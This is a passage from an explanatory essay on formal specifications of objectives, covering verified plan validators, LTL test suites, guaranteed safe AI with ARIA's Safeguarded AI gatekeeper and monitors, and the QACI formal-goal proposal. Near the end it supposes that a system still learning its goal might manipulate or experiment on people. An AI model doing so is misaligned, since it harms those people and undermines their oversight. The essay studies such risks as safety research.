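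Abdulaziz and Koller used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, which checks every step of a proof, to define what makes a plan valid. They then wrote a validator and proved that it accepts exactly the plans that meet the definition.

Writing such a definition forces people to settle questions that a language leaves open. In PDDL, for example, an object can have "either" of several types. Suppose the robot may lift anything that is either a box or a crate, and one object in the warehouse is either a crate or a pallet. On one reading, the robot may lift the object because crates are on both lists. Abdulaziz and Lammich, whose earlier work Abdulaziz and Koller extended, chose a stricter reading that requires every possible type of the object to be allowed, so the robot may not lift it because it could be a pallet.

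Abdulaziz and Koller also found a difference between their verified validator and VAL, the validator that most planning competitions use. VAL requires a minimum gap, set by the user, between actions that affect each other. Suppose a gate finishes opening at 2 seconds and the robot starts to drive through it at 2.005 seconds. VAL rejects this plan if the minimum gap is 0.01 seconds. The verified validator accepts it because its definition allows any gap greater than zero and it calculates with exact fractions. In tests on problems from a 2014 competition, however, the two validators gave the same verdict on every plan. The verified one was slower but never took more than a second.

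Abdulaziz and Koller did not verify the parser, which converts the text of a PDDL file into the form that the definition uses, so a parsing error could still change a verdict. A proof also can't show that the definition is the one people want. Somebody has to read the definition to judge that, so Abdulaziz and Koller wrote a short one and proved it equivalent to a longer one that closely follows the original account of PDDL.

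A validator can confirm that a plan works, but it cannot confirm that no plan exists. *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (2025) addresses that problem.

### Choosing cases for a conformance suite

If the parties want to keep their own software, they can write a conformance suite, which is a list of cases with agreed verdicts. Each party runs the cases through its software, and any result that doesn't match the agreed verdict reveals a difference in reading.

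Suppose a suite for F(dock), "the robot eventually docks", contains 1,000 runs, and the latest that any robot first docks is step 5,000. Software that requires the robot to dock within 5,000 steps will pass the whole suite. The parties could add a run that docks at step 6,000, but a deadline of 6,000 would then fit. *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples* (ten Cate, Fisman and colleagues, 2026) shows that, on finite traces with at least two predicates, any version of LTL that includes "until" contains formulas that no finite set of examples can single out.

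Ten Cate and colleagues propose using patterns as well as single examples. The pattern "any number of steps away from the dock, then a step at the dock" stands for infinitely many traces. F(dock) accepts all of them, while a formula with a deadline rejects some, so this one pattern rules out every deadline. Patterns help with some parts of LTL, but ten Cate and colleagues suspect that they can't single out every LTL formula. The parties also need a solver to check a pattern, because they can't run infinitely many traces.

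A suite can still rule out the readings that people are likely to have. Take four readings of the robot's objective, all of which include F(dock):

- strong: the robot must be slow until the person leaves, and the person must leave
- weak: the person may stay forever
- exclusive: the robot must stop being slow when the person leaves
- first step only: the rule about people applies only at the start of the run, because the reader has overlooked G

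Three runs are enough to tell them apart.

| Run | Strong | Weak | Exclusive | First step only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot starts at its dock with nobody near. A person then arrives and stays forever. | reject | accept | reject | accept |
| A person is near at the start and soon leaves. The robot drives slowly to its dock and stays there. | accept | accept | reject | accept |
| Nobody is near at the start. The robot later drives fast past a person, then docks and stays there. | reject | reject | reject | accept |

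No two columns are the same, so the verdicts identify the reading. A thousand runs in which the robot slows down for people and speeds up as soon as they leave would not separate any of the four readings. Separating k different readings takes at most k − 1 cases, because each new case can separate at least two readings that agreed on all the earlier ones. Parties questioning somebody one case at a time can follow Fakhoury and colleagues' rule of asking about the case that divides the remaining readings most evenly.

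The suite also needs wrong answers that the specification should reject. Lahiri describes a specification for finding the common elements of two lists, which required every element of the result to be in both lists and forbade duplicates. Expert reviewers had rated it "strong", but it accepted an empty result for any two lists. An automatic check that replaced correct outputs with wrong ones exposed the fault.

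Cases and formulas both depend on how their terms are defined, so the parties should also keep a glossary. The entry for "near" would give the distance, the instrument used to measure it and the point on the robot to measure from. Each entry also needs a version number, because otherwise an evaluator might apply the definition for a new scanner to logs from the old one. Differences can remain even with a glossary, since the copyright coders agreed on their terms but still wrote different rules.

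Even specialists in formal specification would benefit from a glossary. Lahiri uses "sound" and "complete" the other way round from Dai and colleagues. If an evaluator calls a specification "sound but incomplete", a developer who follows Dai and colleagues will conclude that it rejects some good behaviour, while one who follows Lahiri will conclude that it accepts some bad behaviour.

### Mistakes that both parties make

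All of these procedures compare formal readings, so they can miss a misunderstanding that both parties share. Suppose the developer and the evaluator both think F(dock) means the robot goes to its dock and stays there. They both write F(dock), and an equivalence checker finds their formulas equivalent. A verified checker would apply the formula correctly and accept a robot that reaches its dock and then drives away.

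Questions about cases are more likely to expose the mistake, because people judge the runs themselves. But PICK mainly shows examples on which the candidates differ, so if every candidate contains F(dock), PICK may never show a robot leaving its dock. In all three runs of the suite above, the robot stays at its dock once it gets there, so both parties would approve the suite without noticing their mistake.

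## Two proposals for complete formal objectives

If a developer and an evaluator both misread F(dock), at worst a robot drives around a warehouse when it should be parked. A shared mistake could do far more damage in the objective of an AI system that runs a power grid or does scientific research on its own. Some researchers still want to specify in formal language everything such a system must avoid, or even everything it should aim for.

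Guaranteed safe AI is a proposal about what a system must avoid. Engineers would model the system's surroundings mathematically and prove that the system stays safe in that model. Formal-goal alignment, a more ambitious proposal, would give a system a goal stated entirely in mathematics, with no words such as "person" for the system to interpret.

### What guaranteed safe AI would prove

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of approaches with three components:

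- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world
- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, in a form that other people can check

Suppose the specification is that the warehouse robot never touches a person while it is moving. The robot never drives faster than 1 metre per second, and it brakes whenever somebody is within 3 metres. The world model contains four assumptions: the scanner detects everyone before they come within 3 metres, the brakes take effect at most 0.2 seconds later, braking then reduces the robot's speed by at least 1 metre per second every second, and nobody walks towards the robot faster than 1.5 metres per second.

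The gap closes by at most 2.5 metres per second, so at least 2.5 metres remain when the brakes take effect. Let d be the distance to the person in metres and v the robot's speed, and consider the quantity

B = d − v²/2 − 1.5v

While the robot brakes, d falls by at most v + 1.5 per second. Because v falls by at least 1 per second, v²/2 + 1.5v falls by at least v + 1.5 per second, so B never decreases. B is at least 2.5 − 0.5 − 1.5 = 0.5 when the brakes take effect, and it equals d once the robot has stopped, so the robot stops at least half a metre from the person.

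A function like B is a certificate. Finding one can be difficult, but an evaluator can check this one in a few lines without knowing how the developer found it. For complicated systems, *Safeguarded AI* (Nora Ammann, 2026) proposes having AI search for the certificate and keeping the program that checks it small enough to trust.

The world model also gives the specification's terms their meaning. In the proof, "distance to a person" is the variable d, and "touches" means that d is 0. A developer and an evaluator who share the model cannot disagree about whether a simulated run contains a collision. Without a world model, they could state requirements only about the robot's inputs and outputs, such as "brake when the scanner reads less than 3 metres". A proof about those alone would not show that people are safe.

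The developer and the evaluator can still disagree about real runs. If the robot is pulling a trolley and the trolley hits somebody, d may never have reached 0, because the model contains no trolley. The developer could then say that the robot met its specification, while the evaluator could say that it hit a person.

Some requirements are not about single runs. In an appendix, Dalrymple and colleagues treat the specification as a function of both the system's policy and the world model, which allows comparisons with what would have happened otherwise. For example, a specification could require

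P(injury | the robot's policy) ≤ P(injury | the robot is switched off) + 0.000001

in every world model from a given set. Nobody could check this by looking at one log, since the log doesn't show what would have happened with the robot switched off. The world model supplies both probabilities.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is the largest test of these ideas in the documents discussed here. David Dalrymple designed the programme, which has £59 million of backing according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page. The original aim was to build a "gatekeeper", which ARIA described as an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. The gatekeeper was meant to provide quantitative guarantees like those people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation.

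Dalrymple has since cancelled a strand of the programme that would have developed specialised machine learning. He explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models were improving faster than he had expected, so he thought they would soon have most of the necessary abilities. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for the strand to the programme's modelling and verification tools.

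ARIA also dropped a planned second phase of projects on physical systems. It had hoped to demonstrate a safer way to deploy powerful AI than a general-purpose chatbot, but ARIA says rapid progress disproved its hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. By May 2026, Ammann, who had succeeded Dalrymple as director, also considered international agreement on a gatekeeper less likely. The programme now focuses on tools and cybersecurity and is due to end in late 2027.

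ARIA asked its theory teams for a single, dissertation-length definition of the syntax and formal semantics of languages for world models, specifications, neural-network controllers and proof certificates. If the teams succeed, a developer and an evaluator could both look up what every construct means, which users of the first version of VNN-LIB could not do.

Ammann expects specifications to include probabilistic temporal logic and counterfactual queries, such as a limit on the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. The models should be able to combine software, physical motion, chance and neural networks. They should also allow for Knightian uncertainty, where people can give a range of possibilities but cannot assign probabilities to them. The set of braking rates in the robot's model is a simple example.

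The programme is investing in stochastic dynamic coloured Petri nets, among other languages. An ordinary Petri net is a diagram in which tokens move between places. In the warehouse, one token could represent a free charging dock and two others could represent robots. A robot could start charging only by taking the dock's token. In the extended version, tokens can carry data, such as a battery level, which can change continuously and at random. In September, ARIA (2026) published an introduction that uses an industrial gas supply chain, a fleet of trucks and a semiconductor factory as examples.

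The cybersecurity work has a stronger track record. Ammann cites an earlier US programme, HACMS, whose formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Dalrymple's leading idea in late 2025 was a formally verified firewall for connections between power stations, water systems and similar infrastructure. A firewall is well suited to proof because much of what it handles is already data, but it provides less evidence about whether anyone could adequately model a hospital or a city.

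As AI takes over the search for proofs, Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people must still understand. She wants tools that show reviewers edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. These tools may be as important as the proofs, given how badly people did at finding the losing runs in capture the flag.

A proof must also convince people outside the team that produced it. Ammann notes that a regulator needs good reason to believe that a proof is about the system in question. A developer might prove something about one version of a controller and install the next version. An evaluator could then check the certificate correctly and still not know whether the proof applies to the robot in the warehouse.

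### Can anyone model the world and specify harm?

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that building systems that provably satisfy human-specified requirements is the only way to guarantee safe, controlled artificial general intelligence, and that doing so will soon be technically feasible. The first claim is partly right because testing alone cannot cover every situation, but a proof guarantees safety only if its assumptions are true.

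In the robot example, an oily floor might reduce braking to 0.5 metres per second squared. The robot would then need 4 metres to stop once the brakes take effect, and it might have only 2.5. A worker could also step out from behind a shelf 1 metre away. In both cases the proof would remain correct, but the robot could hit somebody.

Small probabilities are especially hard to guarantee. Suppose a verifier proves that the chance of a collision is at most one in a million per shift, but there is a 1% chance that the world model is badly wrong. The true chance of a collision could then be as high as about 1%, and a better proof would not reduce it.

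*Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* similarly argues that once an implementation has been proved to meet its specification, attackers can no longer exploit differences between the two, but they can still exploit differences between the specification and the world. It therefore treats formal verification as one layer of defence among several, and criticises earlier position papers for taking the opposite view.

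Dalrymple and colleagues, who advocate guaranteed safe AI, reply that a model need not describe the whole world exactly to be useful, provided it covers what matters to the specification and uses cautious assumptions where people know little. For the robot, engineers could widen the range of braking rates to include oily floors. This would reduce the robot's performance, because the proof would then require a lower speed or a longer braking distance.

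A monitor can also compare the model's predictions with what happens. If the robot slows down by only 0.5 metres per second in its first second of braking, the model is wrong, and the robot can switch to a slower backup controller. Ammann includes both monitors and backup controllers in the programme's plans. This reply is convincing for errors that show up early enough for the robot to react, but much less so for errors whose first sign is an accident.

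Specifying harm is a separate problem, because even a perfect model of the world would not determine which outcomes are acceptable. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a safety specification does not need to express everything people value. It can rule out particular serious outcomes and can be stricter than necessary. Such a specification is much easier to write for a robot that must not hit people than for an AI system that gives political advice.

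Like the competing definitions of harm, a comparison with "doing nothing" needs a default. Suppose an AI system controls a power grid during a storm and the chance of a blackout is 4%. The chance might be 2% if doing nothing means leaving the old control software in charge, and 10% if it means freezing every setting. The AI system therefore makes a blackout more likely compared with the first default and less likely compared with the second. The developer and the evaluator could share the world model, agree on all three probabilities and still disagree about whether the system meets its specification.

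Ammann treats such choices as partly up to the people they affect. The programme's social research studies how groups can discuss which risks are acceptable, and how mathematical bargaining methods can combine their preferences. These methods could turn conflicting views into a single specification, but people would first have to accept the method.

### Defining a goal by what somebody would say

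Supporters of formal-goal alignment worry that a very capable system may replace the concepts in its world model that its developers used to define its goal, as the diamond-making machine does when it discovers nuclei. Orthogonal, a research organisation founded in 2023, therefore wants a goal made entirely of mathematics, because an equation's meaning stays the same when the system revises its model of physics.

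No one has an equation for a good future, so these proposals define a good future indirectly, through a person's answers. Paul Christiano published an early version, *A formalization of indirect normativity*, in 2012. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for goals that specify a way of finding out what is valuable. Christiano's definition has three steps.

1. Collect a large amount of data about a person, such as brain scans and records of her behaviour. Define a mathematical model of her as whatever best explains the data, with more weight on simpler explanations.
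2. Define a virtual environment, with a computer of unlimited speed and memory, in which the modelled person can think for as long as she likes.
3. Define U as the utility function that she eventually produces there.

Nobody has to run this process. U is a definite mathematical object even if no computer could ever calculate it, just as π has a definite digit at positions nobody has calculated. An AI system could still make reasonable guesses about U. For example, it could be fairly confident that a thoughtful person would not produce a utility function that rewards killing everyone.

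With the unlimited computer, the modelled person could simulate other people to advise her, or whole civilisations to check her reasoning. This makes the definition powerful, but we would have to trust her judgement after an enormous amount of thought in an environment unlike any that people have experienced. Christiano later said that he did not consider the proposal an adequate solution to controlling AI.

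### The question-answer counterfactual interval

Orthogonal's main candidate for a formal goal is the question-answer counterfactual interval, or QACI, which its founder, Tamsin Leake, introduced in 2022. It replaces the model of a brain with a real event. Somebody receives a file containing a question, thinks for a fixed period, perhaps a day, and saves an answer in another file. The real question can be random data, because its main purpose is to mark a place in the world.

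The mathematical definition then works roughly as follows.

1. Consider every universe that a computer program could generate, with more weight on universes that have shorter programs.
2. Locate the question file and the answer file in those universes.
3. Replace the contents of the question file with a different question, let the universe run on from that moment, and read what appears in the answer file.
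4. Use this procedure as a function that takes any question and returns the answer the person would have given.
5. Ask her for a utility function, and score each action the AI system could take by how good its expected results are according to that function.

Step 3 is the counterfactual in the name. The person actually received random data, but the definition refers to what she would have written if the file had contained the question "What should a powerful AI system aim for?"

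One day is not long enough to answer that well, so the person can ask for more time by including notes in her answer, with an instruction to put them in the next question file. The next counterfactual day begins with her reading those notes. After 30,000 such days, about 82 years of work would have gone into the project, although the real person would have lived through only one of those days. Each day starts from the same morning, so she never gets old or tired, but she remembers nothing from earlier days except what is in the notes. If one day's notes contain a mistake, she may repeat it on every later day.

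QACI's formula does not contain any moral principles. It describes how to consult somebody who can think about morality in the ordinary way. This partly avoids a common objection to formal goals, which is that no formula could capture people's morality because they do not use formulas to decide what is right. The person consulted must still turn her conclusions into a utility function, though she could write one that consults her again about difficult cases.

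### Finding one file in the universe

QACI's formula contains no term for a person or a file, but it works only if it picks out a particular file on a particular computer, so it still has to refer to something in the world.

Random data makes the file easy to recognise. If the file contains 1,000 random bits, the probability that another string of that length matches them is about 1 in 10³⁰¹. Even if the universe contained 10¹⁰⁰ other such strings, a chance match would be practically impossible.

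But "locating" the file requires a rule that extracts it from a description of a universe, and many rules can output the right bits without finding the file there. For example, a program could ignore the description and print the 1,000 bits. To exclude such programs, the definition can favour short rules, with each extra bit of length halving a rule's weight. A program that prints the file has to contain it, so it needs about 1,000 bits. If a rule that finds the real file needs only 400 bits, it gets 2⁶⁰⁰ times as much weight. This preference for simple rules has the same role as the preference for natural interpretations in Lewis's answer to Putnam.

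Copies of the question cause more trouble. Suppose the question is stored both on the computer the person uses and on a backup disk that nobody reads. If the rule locates the backup copy, changing it has no effect on the person, who still sees the random data and gives the same answer whatever the new question is.

In one programming language, a rule for the working copy might take 400 bits and a rule for the backup 403, so the working copy would get eight times as much weight as the backup. In another language, the same rules might take 410 and 403 bits, and the backup would get 128 times as much weight as the working copy. The developer can specify the language in the formula so that the evaluator reads the same definition, but neither can easily tell whether that definition picks out the file they have in mind.

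Somebody could also create copies on purpose, such as a simulation of the person's day that contains the same file but changes what she writes. Christiano raised a related problem in 2016. If a definition gives weight to all simple universes, some of them may contain intelligent beings who work out that somebody is using the definition and try to influence the result. Nobody can list those universes and inspect them, so it is hard to say how serious this problem is.

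### Could an evaluator check the result?

An evaluator could check QACI's definition line by line. But Turing's result about halting programs implies that no program can calculate the weights of all possible universes exactly, so the evaluator cannot compute the exact score of any action.

Any working system would have to use an approximation. Even if the developer and the evaluator read the definition the same way, they could choose different approximations and give opposite verdicts on the same action. They would also have no correct answer to compare with, whereas with the robot they can at least produce a run and examine it.

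Some parts are easier to test. An evaluator could give the chosen person real questions for a day and see whether her notes are clear enough for her to continue without remembering the previous day. Researchers could also try the location rule in a tiny artificial universe, where a computer can check every short rule. Success would be encouraging, but neither test would show that the definition finds the right file in our universe.

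Even with a perfect definition of the goal, Orthogonal would still need an AI system that takes a formal goal as input and pursues it. Its researchers do not think current AI systems work this way, and they regard designing one that does as a separate task.

While the system is still learning what the person would say, it might manipulate people or experiment on them to improve its guesses. QACI offers some protection because the relevant day is already in the past, so manipulating people now cannot change the correct answer. The system would also have a reason to avoid such experiments if it expected the person to disapprove of them, but this assumes that it gets the most important parts of her answer right from the start.

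### A view from formal verification

In software verification, the "trusted base" is everything where a mistake could lead engineers to accept a faulty system. It always includes the specification, so a complex specification is a serious risk. If any two requirements can interact, 10 requirements have 45 pairs to check, and 100 have 4,950.

Both proposals raise a concern because they have to include people, who did not evolve to be easy to describe in code and whose workings are poorly documented. A safety specification about harm needs some account of what hurts people, and QACI depends on a universe that contains a particular human brain.

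*Simplifying Alignment by Expanding Scope* warns that a complete proof of a wrong specification could leave people worse off by giving them a false sense of security. It also describes how a sceptic can keep asking about what lies beneath a verified program, from the programming language to the hardware and eventually quantum mechanics. Engineers have to stop at some level, and end-to-end verification means proving everything above that level as one unit.

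Proving more in this way can make the specification simpler. Engineers who verify a C program have to trust their formal account of what C programs mean. If they also verify the compiler that turns C into machine instructions, they can state the final theorem about the instructions alone. A mistake in their account of C would then either break the proof or not affect the theorem.

An AI system's model of people could perhaps become an internal detail in the same way. Engineers would state a simpler overall goal and prove that the model helps achieve it, without having to trust the model itself. But it is difficult to find a simple goal that protects people without mentioning them. A firewall has such a goal, since engineers can state which messages it must block. The equivalent for a system that gives medical treatment is much less clear.

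### What they must agree on first

The two proposals require different agreements before a developer and an evaluator can use the formula in the same way.

| | Guaranteed safe AI | QACI |
|---|---|---|
| To read the formula identically | The logic, the world model and what its variables stand for | The logic and the mathematics, including the language that measures simplicity |
| To accept that it applies to the real world | That the model is accurate or cautious enough | That our universe is among those considered, and that the rule locates the right file |
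| To accept it as the right objective | Which harms to count, how much risk to allow and what to compare with | Whom to ask, and whether to trust her answer after a very long chain of notes |
| What the evaluator can check | The certificate, and the model's predictions against measurements | The text of the definition, and small rehearsals of its parts |

Developers and evaluators need to agree on less to read QACI's formula the same way. They don't have to share a sensor or a definition of "person", because the formula uses neither. This is an advantage if the system's concepts are likely to change. But they still have the harder problem of determining whether the formula refers to the person they have chosen, and they have no practical way to do that.

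Guaranteed safe AI requires developers and evaluators to agree on much more at the start, including the meaning of every variable in the model. In return, they can investigate many of their disagreements. If the evaluator doubts that the robot can slow down by 1 metre per second every second, the evaluator can run it on the warehouse floor and measure how quickly it stops.
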